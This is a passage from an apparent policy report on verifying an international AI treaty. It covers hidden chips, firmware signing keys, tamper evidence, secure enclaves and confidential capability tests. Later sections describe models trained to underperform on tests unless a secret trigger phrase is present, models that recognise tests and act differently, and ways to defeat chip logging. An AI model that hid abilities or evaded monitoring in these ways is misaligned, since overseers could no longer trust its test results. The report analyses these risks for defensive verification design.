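The last row is out of reach in practice. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates what a national project could do with 27 million H100-equivalents, and its figures would imply about 45 days for 20,000 chips. Two to five months seems a fair range for one run. A developer would also need computing power for trial runs, and spreading the chips over several sites would slow the work. Even if these problems tripled the longest time in the first column, the state would have its model in about 14 months.

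Such a site would not stand out. An H100 draws about 700 watts, or roughly twice that including its share of cooling and other equipment, so 20,000 of them need about 28 megawatts. Split evenly across four sites, they would need 7 megawatts per site, about as much as a medium-sized factory.

The result seems to conflict with *AI 2040* because the two calculations have different endpoints. *Introducing Plan A* reports that a state with a hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The group estimates when a covert project could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, and defeat a rival that openly uses nearly all the other chips. A small project could train a forbidden model in months and still lose to that rival. The group's median estimate for a hidden project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for detection.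 If those chips worked together at 40% of their 8-bit speed, they could do 10^26 FLOP in about a day.

A treaty meant to stop either side from winning a race can therefore tolerate a hidden 1% or so, at least for some years, but one that forbids any new model above 10^26 FLOP can't, because a single such model would violate it. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that even the first kind of treaty would eventually fail, because once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, a few scattered supercomputers could break the deal.

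### Known chips with unknown users

A registry records where a chip is, but people can use the chip from anywhere. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that an Indonesian telecommunications company bought 32 server racks with 2,304 of Nvidia's chips and rented them to a Chinese start-up. The chips never entered China, and the export rules allowed the arrangement. Under a treaty, someone would have to decide which Prover was responsible for that work. Indonesia's accounts could include the start-up's models if both countries took part, but if Indonesia stayed out, the chips would effectively be hidden.

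The snapshots, replays and proofs in earlier sections are meant to match each use to a declared model. Because they only sample the work, undeclared models could still take up a small share of it, and the Verifier has to add that share to the margin in the accounts. If the accounts leave 1% unexplained, and the sampling can't rule out undeclared models in another 1% of the work, the Prover again has the 20,000 chips from the example.

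### Models from elsewhere

A state could have trained model F before the treaty and kept it on a disk. Chips didn't log their work then, so inspectors would have to reconstruct past training from company records, electricity bills and interviews, and they could never be certain that no undeclared model had been trained.

How much an old secret model matters depends on the treaty. If the permitted models keep improving, as in *AI 2040*, the secret model loses its advantage after a few years. A treaty that freezes development, as MIRI's draft would, keeps a secret model from just before the freeze near the frontier for as long as the treaty lasts. It would also give states a reason to finish as many models as possible before signing.

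**Stolen models** need no training, so a state that steals a rival's declared model could run it on hidden chips immediately. If the state ran it on monitored chips, the model's hashes would not match any on the state's own list, but only the original owner could identify the model for inspectors.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Inspectors can recognise exact copies on monitored chips, since anybody can hash a public file, and a treaty could add the published models to every state's list. But inspectors can't stop somebody from running a copy elsewhere or fine-tuning it. According to a critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, *AI 2040* would ban further advanced open-weight models. The review objects that people could then use advanced AI only on monitored computers. A reply on behalf of the plan's authors says that the plan would still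 work reasonably well without the ban. A ban would also come too late for models that people have already downloaded.

Distillation also gets around the premise about chips, since a state could train a new model on the answers of permitted model C. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, a thousand chips running C could produce a trillion tokens of worked solutions in less than six days. Training a model with 30 billion weights on those tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which a thousand hidden H100s could do in just over five days. The new model would be weaker than C in most respects, but it might still be good enough at the one skill that worried the treaty's drafters.

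### Covering every copy

A rule on deployment is harder to verify than a rule on training. Training a large model takes months on thousands of chips, which gives inspectors many chances to notice it, but copying the trained model takes minutes. Scher and Thiergart point out that many rules, such as one requiring safeguards wherever a model is used, depend on monitoring every copy. If inspectors miss even one copy, the owner can use it for anything.

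Some proposals would keep the weights inside a few closely watched, high-security data centres, so that there are no other copies to look for. *Introducing Plan A* describes how such a site might work. The data links out of the building are so slow that copying a model would take decades. At one kilobyte per second, for example, sending out a terabyte of weights would take about 32 years. Guards also search people for storage devices.

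This would require monitoring a few exits instead of searching the whole country, which seems the best available answer for new models. But weights are usually secured to protect the owner from thieves, and under a treaty the owner may be the one who wants a secret copy. The rival's guards or equipment would therefore also have to be at the exits from the first day of training. This would not cover copies that left earlier or models that are already public. Slow links also limit how many users the model can serve.

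### How strong a conclusion the evidence allows

The table sorts the possible conclusions for a state with a million chips. It assumes that the logging equipment is honest.

| Conclusion | What the Verifier could claim |
| --- | --- |
| No undeclared model ran on 1% of the monitored chips for a whole month | High probability: a sample of 242 chips gives a 90% chance of catching it |
| No hidden site rivals the largest AI data centres | High probability: it would use as much power as a city |
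| No undeclared training run took place on known chips | Only a limit on its size, set by the unexplained share of computing |
| No undeclared training run took place on hidden chips | Only a limit on its size, and the limit rests on expert guesses |
| No undeclared model serves a large share of the population | Probably, if nearly all chips are known and the accounts balance |
| No undeclared model runs on a hundred hidden chips | Nothing useful |
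| No old, stolen or distilled model exists on a disk | Nothing useful |

A treaty could be written to fit these limits. A state could promise that none of its undeclared models has used more than a stated amount of computing since the treaty began, instead of promising that it has none. For a state with a million H100s and 2% of their computing unexplained, that amount would be about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP a year. Negotiators would then have to decide whether to accept undeclared models below that amount.

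## Who controls the hardware and the signing keys

The conclusions about monitored chips hold only if the chips log accurately. The Prover owns those chips and keeps them in its own buildings, and a company in one of the two rival states probably designed them. However many checks the Verifier adds, it must still trust some component or key, which security engineers call a root of trust. Every other check depends on this root, so if it is compromised, the checks can all pass and still be wrong.

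### The chain behind one signed snapshot

Suppose a chip logs the hash of a piece of model C at noon on 5 March and signs the entry, and an inspector reads it in June. The chip signs with a number called a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching number called a public key. The inspector's confidence in the entry depends on five links.

1. The chip has its own private key, which its owner should be unable to read or replace. It signs the entry with this key.
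2. The chip's firmware decides when to take a snapshot and what to sign. Whoever approves the firmware signs it with a different key, and one such key can cover every chip of the same type.
3. When the chip starts, a small permanent program checks the signature on the firmware and refuses to run firmware without a valid one. This check is the core of a feature called secure boot.
4. A log stores the signed entry, either on the chip or on a server the Verifier trusts.
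5. A registry lists each chip's serial number and public key, so the inspector can tell which chip made the signature.

The chip's roots of trust are its private key and its start-up program, because nothing checks that program before it runs. The table shows who could defeat each link.

| Link | Who could defeat it | What might expose them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip key | The factory, if it installs the key and keeps a copy; the designer, if the chip chooses its key predictably; the Prover, by extracting the key | Damage to the chip; conflicting entries for the same moment |
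| Firmware signature | Whoever holds the signing key | Examining the firmware |
| Start-up check | The designer or factory, by building in a way around it; the Prover, by disabling it or using a flaw | Taking sample chips apart; a record of time spent without approved firmware |
| Log | The Prover, by deleting entries | A protected count of all entries |
| Registry | Anyone who can add false entries | Visits to compare serial numbers |

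A Verifier with a copy of a chip's private key could forge an entry that showed an undeclared model and then accuse the Prover of a violation. Even if the Verifier never forged one, the Prover could dismiss a genuine entry as a forgery. Each chip should therefore generate its own key, and nobody should have a copy.

A valid firmware signature doesn't prove that the firmware logs anything. Shavit notes that the chipmaker may have previously signed versions that don't log, so chips need a feature that stops owners from reinstalling them. An owner could also delay the update until just before an inspection, so each chip may have to prove at an earlier date that it has the new version. If the chipmaker is working with the Prover, the approved firmware may contain a hidden way to turn logging off.

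Many chips let their owners disable secure boot. Baker and colleagues suggest a firmware update that removes this option, although companies that tried this before left flaws that people exploited. They also suggest a counter that can only go up and advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. An inspector could then see that a chip had run unmonitored for part of the year, even if it was running approved firmware on the day of the visit.

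### Evidence of tampering

A tamper-proof chip would resist any physical attack, while a tamper-evident chip only has to show signs that an attack took place. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for a treaty, as it is for the IAEA's nuclear inspections. It is easier to achieve, and it suits cases where the Prover wants to keep appearing compliant.

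Inspectors would check a random sample of chips for damage. Suppose the Prover has tampered with 1% of its chips and an inspector notices the damage half the time. By the 3/n rule, about 600 inspections would give a 95% chance of catching at least one case. A Prover might try to avoid detection by reporting the damaged chips as broken and throwing them away, so the treaty would need to require owners to hand over broken chips for examination.

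Cankaya trusts signs of damage less, because nobody knows the full capabilities of a rival's laboratories. A state can buy the same equipment and practise on it in secret until its attack works reliably. He considers seals and signing keys useful but wants cameras, sensors or guards to watch the monitoring hardware for as long as it is in use. Continuous watching would catch an attack that leaves no trace, but it would require a permanent foreign presence, or at least foreign cameras, inside the data centre.

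### Who holds the firmware key

The parties would probably argue most about who controls the firmware key, because that party could stop millions of chips from logging. Someone who steals a single chip's private key can forge only that chip's log.

The company that sells a chip usually holds its signing key. If China's data centres use chips from Nvidia, an American company, and the United States is the Verifier, China may fear that the US government will make Nvidia sign firmware that spies on Chinese models or shuts the chips down. If American data centres use the same chips and China is the Verifier, China may fear that the US government will make Nvidia sign firmware that skips the snapshots. The United States would have the same fear about China's government making Huawei sign such firmware for chips in Chinese data centres. Nvidia and Huawei could both be honest and still be unable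 to refuse their own governments. Chip manufacturing isn't obviously neutral either, since most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

The Verifier could hold the signing key instead of the chip vendor. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to cancel the vendor's authority over the chips and transfer it to the Verifier, which would stop the vendor from helping the Prover cheat. However, the Prover would then depend on its rival for security fixes to some of its most valuable computers. The Prover could insist on reading the code of each update before installing it. This would protect it from unwanted changes, but the Verifier could still delay the fixes.

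An international body would belong to neither side, but an office with the key to millions of chips would be an obvious target for both countries' intelligence services. It would also need staff who could find a well-hidden flaw in firmware, and many people with that skill work for chip companies or governments. If a state left the treaty, its chips would still accept only firmware that the body had signed. The other parties might see this as a useful deterrent to leaving, but it would also give states a reason to refuse such chips.

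The remaining option is to make the chips accept firmware only if several parties have signed it. Suppose each keyholder has a 5% chance in a given year of having its key stolen and a 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign. If these events are independent, the risks are as follows.

| Arrangement | Thieves can approve bad firmware | Nobody can approve a good update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One keyholder | 5% | 5% |
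| Two keyholders, both must sign | 0.25% | About 10% |
| Five keyholders, any three must sign | About 0.1% | About 0.1% |

The last arrangement looks much better than the others, but states don't act independently. If the United States and an ally held two of the five keys, and China and an ally held another two, the fifth keyholder would decide every dispute and could help one side approve firmware that the other thought was a trap. Neither rival is likely to accept that, so a treaty would probably have to require signatures from both, which would let either one block updates.

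A veto does limited harm if the chips can keep running the last approved version, but much more if they need regular permission to keep working. Baker and colleagues discuss licences that chips would have to renew, so that an undeclared data centre would soon become useless. A Verifier that issued the licences could also shut down a compliant data centre during a crisis. To avoid this, they suggest that a few of the Prover's own chips issue the licences while the Verifier watches all the messages to and from them. The Verifier would learn which chips were running but couldn't stop them. The Prover would keep spare licensing chips somewhere secure, in case of sabotage.

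Shavit's central server has the same weakness, because chips stay paused after each snapshot until the server replies. The Verifier could gradually halt a data centre by not replying.

### Stolen and lost keys

When someone steals a key, the parties have to revoke it, meaning they stop accepting its signatures. Revoking a chip key is fairly simple, because only the registry and the people who use it need to know. Deciding whether to trust the chip's earlier entries is harder. If the Verifier's server received an entry in March and the theft took place in May, the thief can't have forged it. If the entries were stored only on the chip and nobody knows when the theft happened, all of them are in doubt.

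Revoking a firmware key is harder because the chips have to stop accepting it. Many chips would have no internet connection, and the Prover controls what reaches them. The Verifier would need proof from each chip that it had received the revocation notice, or inspectors would have to check. A false notice could also stop a whole country's chips from accepting updates, so revoking a key should require as many signatures as approving firmware.

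If the parties lose the firmware key, existing firmware keeps working but nobody can sign a fix for it. The chips should therefore leave the factory with a second public key in permanent memory, and the matching private key should stay in a vault. Losing a chip's private key does less damage. The chip's old entries remain valid because the registry still has the public key, and the chip can be retired or given a new key under supervision.

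The weights in the Prover's openings have to stay with the Prover, but outsiders could help keep the 32-byte key that regenerates the secret random values. No single outsider should hold the whole key, because a rival that obtained it could check whether a stolen copy of the weights was genuine.

The Prover could divide the key by secret sharing. In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder receives one other point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. The exact version uses whole numbers modulo a large prime, so a single point reveals nothing about the secret. Using a curve with more bends requires more holders to cooperate. The Prover could then no longer escape an inspection by claiming to have lost the random values, although it could still claim to have lost the weights.

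Someone also has to keep the requests and answers behind the logged hashes, and these may include medical records or military secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers store their own data, that small ones be exempt, or that the Verifier use the hashes to choose a small random sample for the Prover to keep. The Prover has already committed to those records, so it can't change them after learning which ones the Verifier chose. They estimate that storage would add only around 0.01% to the cost of running a large model. They also suggest deleting data after perhaps a few days, but then an inspector in June couldn't go back to a suspicious record from March.

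### How far to trust today's secure chips

Some processors already have a protected area called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an enclave encrypts data in memory and decrypts it only for a calculation. The enclave is meant to protect the data even if someone has taken over the operating system. It can also sign a statement identifying the software it is running, so it could provide several links of the chain at once.

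The best argument for enclaves is that they are commercially available, so a treaty could start with machines that both countries' companies already use. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that Google, Microsoft and Tencent sell cloud services based on them, and that other hardware approaches are further from production or need entirely new chips.

But their security record is poor. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke one of Intel's certified security components with a laptop in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 flaws found in 2024 in Intel and AMD enclaves and related security hardware. Some products have improved. For example, secure boot on an up-to-date iPhone is much harder to get around than it was ten years ago. Most of the experts Baker and colleagues interviewed on the subject recommended a separate module that handles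 only security, but leading AI chips lack one. No update can fix a flaw in the permanent start-up program.

University researchers broke the newest Intel and AMD enclaves in 2025 using physical access to the machines. The companies replied that they don't design these products to resist that kind of physical attack. Their reply implies that the products are unsuitable for treaty verification, where the building's owner is the party under suspicion, though it may be reasonable for cloud customers who trust the owner. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), likewise concluded that enclaves can't protect data against a hostile administrator who makes targeted attacks, though it still considers them useful as one layer of defence. Researchers were still finding more flaws in 2026, according to the blog post *Confidential Computing’s Inconvenient Truth* (2026).

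Baker and colleagues conclude that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, though they allow that existing features might prove good enough. They think secure versions are possible with a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips. Separate monitoring devices avoid the worst of these problems because engineers can design them mainly for security and attach them to existing chips. Until research advances, however, Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get around these devices too. They consider the most readily available methods to be those that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) expresses the same doubt about the security of existing chips against a well-resourced state.

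### Could rivals trust the same chip?

Other researchers want to design a chip that both sides can examine. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes adding "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" to AI chips, with fully open designs that could withstand tampering by states. In one version, a separate guarantee processor shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors everything that goes in or out. The report recommends building this processor from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two published designs for a root of trust.

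Ansari compares the guarantee processor with two other ways to measure what a chip does. One spreads up to 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip. They would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors, and an attacker would have to defeat many of them, but no single protective wall would surround them. The other uses counters already in the H100. This would be the cheapest option and, in Ansari's view, the weakest, because engineers built the counters for finding faults. The guarantee processor is easier to protect than scattered blocks, but if it fails, the whole check fails, and nobody has published the overhead of passing all of the chip's data through it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) supports the idea only as one layer among several.

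An open design lets both sides look for flaws, but it doesn't show that the factory followed the design or that the open part controls the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that the open part could be a decoy. To check, inspectors can strip a chip layer by layer, up to 100 layers in a modern one, and scan it with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip. If 300 randomly chosen chips all matched the design, the Verifier could be 95% confident that the factory had altered fewer than 1% of them, provided that the scans detect any change. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $9 million, which is very little for a treaty of this kind.

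Cankaya doubts that the scans would detect every change. Researchers have hidden malicious functions in a chip by changing only how the factory treats the silicon, without adding or moving any circuits, and he considers such changes almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful and cite work suggesting that targeted scans may find some very subtle additions. Inspectors would also have to prove that the original design contains no deliberate flaw, which gets harder as the chip gets more complex.

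Cankaya therefore recommends that researchers largely give up on making a complex chip that two rivals can both trust, which he considers close to impossible. Arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build shared electronics for checking nuclear warheads, and he says they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In his design, each side uses its own devices to check the other's results. The only parts both sides must trust are simple ones such as optical splitters, which inspectors can take to a laboratory at short notice.

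Baker (2023) is more hopeful. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, he expects that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI will be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. That preparation includes developing secure ways to check hardware, so his optimism depends on solving the problem that Cankaya wants to avoid.

If two devices used for cross-checking disagree, the mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong, and either state could sabotage its own device to prevent an unwelcome verdict. A third party's device helps only if both sides accept it as neutral. The devices could also share a flaw, so Cankaya wants them to use independently sourced parts and as little common software as possible. Independent sourcing will be difficult for the fast chips, which come from very few factories. Cankaya's simple device limits the damage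 from a shared flaw in those chips by withholding the recorded answer from them.

His approach still needs signing keys, because the network taps sign their hashes. But the Prover can recompute those hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so false ones would be hard to hide. A weight snapshot can't be checked from outside in this way, because only the chip can read its own memory. If Cankaya is right about shared chips, weight snapshots can't be the main evidence between rivals, and a declared-model scheme would have to depend on recorded traffic and timed memory tests.

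Separate devices could also be ready sooner than measurement built into AI chips. Cankaya wants them to be installable within weeks or months. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that a scheme using narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres could work within a few years if governments make a serious effort. For measurement built into AI chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough chips have it. If development began in January 2027, use would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a similar estimate of six to ten years for special verification chips. A treaty signed before such chips are widespread would have to rely mainly on devices outside the chip and on people to guard them.

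## Testing a declared model against capability limits without seeing its weights

Even a perfect log shows only which model a chip ran. A treaty would probably also restrict what the declared models can do, and the Verifier would have to check that they meet those restrictions without obtaining the weights. In Baker and colleagues' framework, this is question 1B, whether declared models have the required properties.

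### What a treaty could limit

The simplest limit is on training compute, for example 10^26 FLOP per model. Verifiers can check it from the training record and compute accounts without running the model. A model with one trillion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of text would take about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the limit. But total compute is a poor guide to any particular skill, and a small distilled model could be dangerous even if it is far below the limit.

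A treaty could instead cap a model's score on an agreed test, for example at 20% on questions about growing dangerous viruses. Running the test on the committed weights would provide evidence of compliance. The treaty would have to specify the test conditions, such as the model's instructions, the tools it can use and the number of attempts it gets.

What the drafters really want is probably to ban a capability, such as guiding an untrained person through making a pathogen. Let S(M, e) be model M's score when the tester uses method e, a particular combination of instructions, tools and attempts. A score limit t requires

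S(M, e₀) ≤ t

for one agreed method e₀. A ban requires S(M, e) ≤ t for every method e that anyone with the model could use. One success disproves the claim that a capability is absent, but each failure rules out only one method. A test can therefore show that a model is at least this capable, never that it is at most this capable.

Baker and colleagues list hypothetical rules that draw on all of these limits. For instance, developers might have to test their models at regular intervals of training compute, or stop deploying a model widely while its risks are unmanageable. Baker and colleagues think drafters may need cautious thresholds, with periodic reviews, where they can't target a danger precisely. One workable approach would be to use compute to decide which models need testing and test scores to decide which pass.

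### A confidential test in order

The test would take place on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides help to secure. In Baker and colleagues' version, the Verifier supplies, guards and operates the machines, so it knows the test ran properly. The Prover controls the room around them, where it blocks cables and radio signals, supervises the operators, searches people for storage devices as they leave, and limits what data comes out. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, proposes a similar "secure neutral data center" that both sides oversee.

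Suppose the Verifier wants to test model C.

1. The Prover commits to model C's weights, and to the architecture and settings needed to run it.
2. The Verifier chooses a secret set of questions. It commits to the questions, the marking scheme and the pass mark, so that it can't switch to a harsher test later.
3. Both sides read the program that will run the test. The program contains neither the weights nor the questions.
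4. The Prover loads the weights into the cluster, and the Verifier loads the questions.
5. The program recomputes both commitments and stops if either one doesn't match.
6. The program puts the questions to model C and marks the answers.
7. The program releases a single result, pass or fail, and the two sides wipe the machines.

Reporting only a pass or fail protects the Prover, because a Verifier that could read the answers could write questions designed to extract information about the model. Baker and colleagues point out that a pass or fail can reveal very little, and that the program can also prevent the test from reading individual weights. A 2 TB model contains 16 trillion bits, while a million one-bit results contain one million bits (125 kilobytes).

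The Verifier needs secrecy too, for its test questions. Harack notes that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and that a Prover who knows the questions can prepare its model for them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could train a model to do worse than it could on particular tasks, which is the kind of preparation that matters most for a capability limit. But if the questions are secret, the Prover can't object to unfair ones. The Verifier could publish samples of the same type, but the Prover would have to trust that they were typical.

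### Why the weights have to come first

If the Prover sees the test questions before it commits to a model, the commitment is almost worthless. An insurer, for example, could build its training data around the test cases, as in the attack by Luck and colleagues, and pass an accuracy test while still denying nearly every other claim. It would have followed the training procedure correctly, so a proof of correct training wouldn't expose the trick.

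Comparing the training data with the test data wouldn't reliably expose it either. Luck and colleagues found that the insurer could add extra copies of the test cases until the two sets looked alike in standard statistical tests. The attack also worked when the company knew only part of the test set. A related attack on privacy certificates needs no test data. The company duplicates some people's records in the training data, which weakens those people's privacy protection while the certificate stays valid.

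The effect was weaker in neural networks than in decision trees. For networks trained on employment records, average accuracy over ten runs was 89% on the test cases and 70% on other data.

The remedy is to draw fresh questions at random after the company has committed, and the number of questions then determines how reliable the test is. Let t be the limit on the score, n the number of questions and δ a margin. If the Verifier passes every model that scores at most t + δ, the chance of failing a model whose true score is within the limit is at most

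2e^(−2nδ²),

and so is the chance of passing a model whose true score is above t + 2δ. The true score is the average over all the questions that the Verifier could have drawn. Luck and colleagues calculate that 10,000 questions and a margin of two percentage points keep both chances below 0.1%.

Applied to a limit of 20%, with both chances at 0.1%, the formula gives these results.

| Questions | Pass mark | True scores that a pass rules out |
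| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 33.8% | Above 47.6% |
| 1,000 | 26.2% | Above 32.3% |
| 10,000 | 21.9% | Above 23.9% |

The formula is cautious, but even a more exact calculation for 200 questions would only rule out true scores above about 40%, twice the limit. The Verifier could protect itself by setting the pass mark below the limit, at 13.8% for 1,000 questions, but some compliant models would then fail. Large tests are the better solution if the Verifier has the resources to write them. If an expert needs two hours to write and check one question about dangerous viruses, 10,000 questions would take about 11 working years.

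Fresh questions also create a conflict over timing. The Verifier should choose them after the Prover commits to the weights, in case the questions leak, but the Prover will want assurance that they weren't picked to make model C fail. The Verifier could commit to a large pool of questions before the Prover commits to the weights. Both sides would then contribute to a random number that selects the test questions from the pool. A leak of the whole pool would still invalidate the test.

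Luck and colleagues designed their remedy for zero-knowledge proofs, where the auditor has to give the company the questions so that it can produce the proof. They think audits are unlikely to be secure if the auditor then reuses questions the company has largely learned. Under a treaty, the Verifier would also be giving its rival a collection of questions about weapons. A trusted cluster avoids both problems because the questions never leave it, so the Verifier can reuse them.

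### Trials so far

Several groups have tried to run tests that hide the model from the tester and the questions from the model's owner. They used secure enclaves in commercial chips rather than guarded clusters like those described above.

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined ran a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The pilot used GPT-2, a public model whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's private questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on the computation and approving it. *Enabling External Scrutiny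 of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) says less precisely that the run took under two hours. The pilot didn't hide the model's architecture from the researcher who wrote the test.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype for Llama 3.1, a family of public models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. The enclave signs the test results, and a public registry lists them so that users can confirm that the model they are using passed.

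*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) later reported the first trial with real secrets on both sides. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on private questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons and from Singapore's AI safety institute. The MLCommons questions, which no model had processed before, covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Google hasn't published the model's size, but it ran on one chip with 80 GB of memory, which can hold at most 80 billion weights at one byte each. The model was therefore probably far smaller than the trillion-weight models that a treaty might cover.

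The system lets Google black out parts of the program that runs its model, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Each side first develops its code against a fake version of the other's files, and nothing runs until both approve. But the engineers couldn't rebuild Gemini from approved functions alone, so some of the code remained uninspected. AVERI, the research institute that ran the MLCommons test, knowingly accepted this.

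A rival government would have more to object to. Google owned the model, supplied the cloud service, and signed and verified the report on what software the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues explain that the protection holds unless the cloud provider and the chipmaker collude. It is reasonable to assume that two companies won't, but not when a single government could compel both. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could see neither the questions nor the answers, but AVERI's staff read and marked the answers. A treaty would have to hide the answers from the tester as well, so a program that both sides trust would have to mark them inside the cluster. The published procedure also doesn't compare the weights with an earlier commitment, so it doesn't establish that Google's customers use the model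 that was tested.

Harack thinks confidential computing is good enough to start with for commercial models, but he wouldn't rely on today's versions to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review delay tests run in an enclave, while the enclave's computing overhead is below 5%. Rival states would presumably take longer to reach those agreements and review the code.

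Liang and colleagues have produced zero-knowledge proofs of a score for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their method takes 131 seconds for 512 tokens, so a test of 10,000 questions of that length would take one machine about 15 days. That is feasible for a government with many machines, but the Prover must have the questions to produce the proof. The trusted cluster therefore seems better for secret tests of dangerous skills.

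### What a pass leaves open

A forbidden model can pass by luck if the Prover has enough attempts. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that one leading developer tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and published the best. If each of 27 slightly different forbidden models has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 75% chance that at least one will pass. A treaty would have to limit the number of submissions or make the test stricter with each one.

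A larger problem is weak elicitation, where the tester fails to get the model's best work. Suppose model C solves a laboratory problem on 5% of attempts. A test that allows one attempt will usually record a failure, but a user who can recognise a correct answer and makes 50 independent attempts will succeed 92% of the time. Better instructions or a search tool can also raise the success rate. The test should therefore allow at least as many attempts and tools as a well-funded laboratory would have.

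Refusals can also hide a capability. A test that checks for harmful answers, like the MLCommons one, gives a good score to a model that could explain how to make a weapon but refuses. That score is useful for assessing a public chatbot, but much less useful when a state holds the model's weights, because the state can retrain the model to stop refusing.

Human auditors could follow up on a promising answer by designing new tests as they go, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow. Baker and colleagues consider this option, but it would expose the auditors to confidential results. The Prover could limit how much they see, or the auditors could volunteer to stay physically isolated. AI auditors are the alternative, since the parties can erase their memory afterwards. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough. Agents have improved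 considerably since then, but both sides would still have to trust the agent they let into the cluster.

### Models that hide an ability

A Prover could also train model C to answer questions about pathogens badly unless the request contains a secret phrase. Making the Prover commit to the weights before seeing the test questions doesn't prevent this, because the model can be trained to answer badly across the whole subject. A phrase of 20 random letters has about 2 × 10^28 possibilities, so testers won't guess it. Luck and colleagues' guarantee would still hold, but only for questions drawn the same way as the test questions, none of which would contain the phrase.

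Such behaviour can occur without anyone planning it, because a model may learn during training to tell tests from ordinary requests and respond to them differently. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest company could recognise tests of its public products from their wording or the internet address they come from, though they add that this may be difficult. In a trusted cluster, there is no address to recognise and the company can't intervene. The model itself could still recognise a test from its wording, especially if the questions look like an exam.

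One reply is to make the test resemble normal use. The Verifier could model its questions on the samples of real requests that the Prover already has to bring into the cluster for re-execution. Another is to examine the model's internal values, which Trask and colleagues note that some safety tests read or alter. An approved program could compare those values on test questions and ordinary requests, and flag a suspicious difference without releasing the values. This could produce false alarms, since the values can also differ simply because one question is about viruses and another asks for a recipe.

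The strongest reply is to let the Verifier fine-tune a copy of the model inside the cluster on correct answers to questions like those in the secret test, then give it the test. This training should remove most refusals and may override a hidden rule for giving bad answers. It also imitates what the state could do after the inspectors leave. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, fine-tuning with 0.01% of that compute would take 1,000 H100 chips running at 40% of top speed about seven hours, and fine-tuning with 1% would take them 29 days.

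The Prover could object that the Verifier had taught the model the forbidden skill instead of uncovering it. The Verifier could test this by giving an older, permitted model the same training. If the older model still fails and model C succeeds, the training alone doesn't explain the result. Model C may have had the skill already or may only learn faster, but a state that owns the weights can exploit either. Fine-tuning could also fail to bring out an ability that the Prover had hidden well, so passing after fine-tuning would be stronger evidence but not proof. Neither the 2024 pilot nor the Gemini trial involved a model deliberately trained to hide an ability, so neither shows how well these methods work against such a model.

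### Passes that go out of date

A pass applies to one set of weights and the methods that testers had at the time. Fine-tuning produces a new file, which the Verifier can also test. New tools can make a system more dangerous without changing its weights, so each pass should have an expiry date. Because the Prover has to keep the openings for the declared set, the Verifier can load exactly the same model C into the cluster two years later and test it with newer tools.

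The tests can become useless within months. As models improve at general skills such as reading scientific papers, harmless models may start to exceed the limit, and the parties will want to raise it. Once most models score near the maximum, the test can no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. A much harder replacement can't separate them at first either, because every model scores near zero and passes. The parties could use tests of several difficulties at once. The treaty could also set out a procedure for replacing tests instead of naming a particular one, but two rivals would then have to agree on new tests every few months.

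A margin can cover some of the improvement between tests. If g is the number of points that better methods might add before the next test, the pass mark becomes

t − δ − g.

With a limit of 50%, a statistical margin of 6 points for 1,000 questions and an allowance, g, of 15 points for better methods, model C would have to score 29% or less. The Verifier could estimate g by retesting old models and measuring how far their scores had risen. Each extra point bans some models that are probably harmless, so the Prover would still argue for a small g, while the Verifier would argue for a large one.

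## What a declaration reveals about a state's secrets

The Verifier learns something about the model even from a test that releases only a pass or a fail, and it can learn more from other parts of the scheme. Even if every commitment includes a secret random value that perfectly hides its contents, the Verifier can still study details such as how many commitments there are, when they appear and which chips are busy at the time.

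### What the Verifier can infer

| What the Verifier sees | What it can infer |
| --- | --- |
| A new root for the list of models | The Prover added or retired a model around that date |
| A proof that the new list extends the old one | The number of entries in each |
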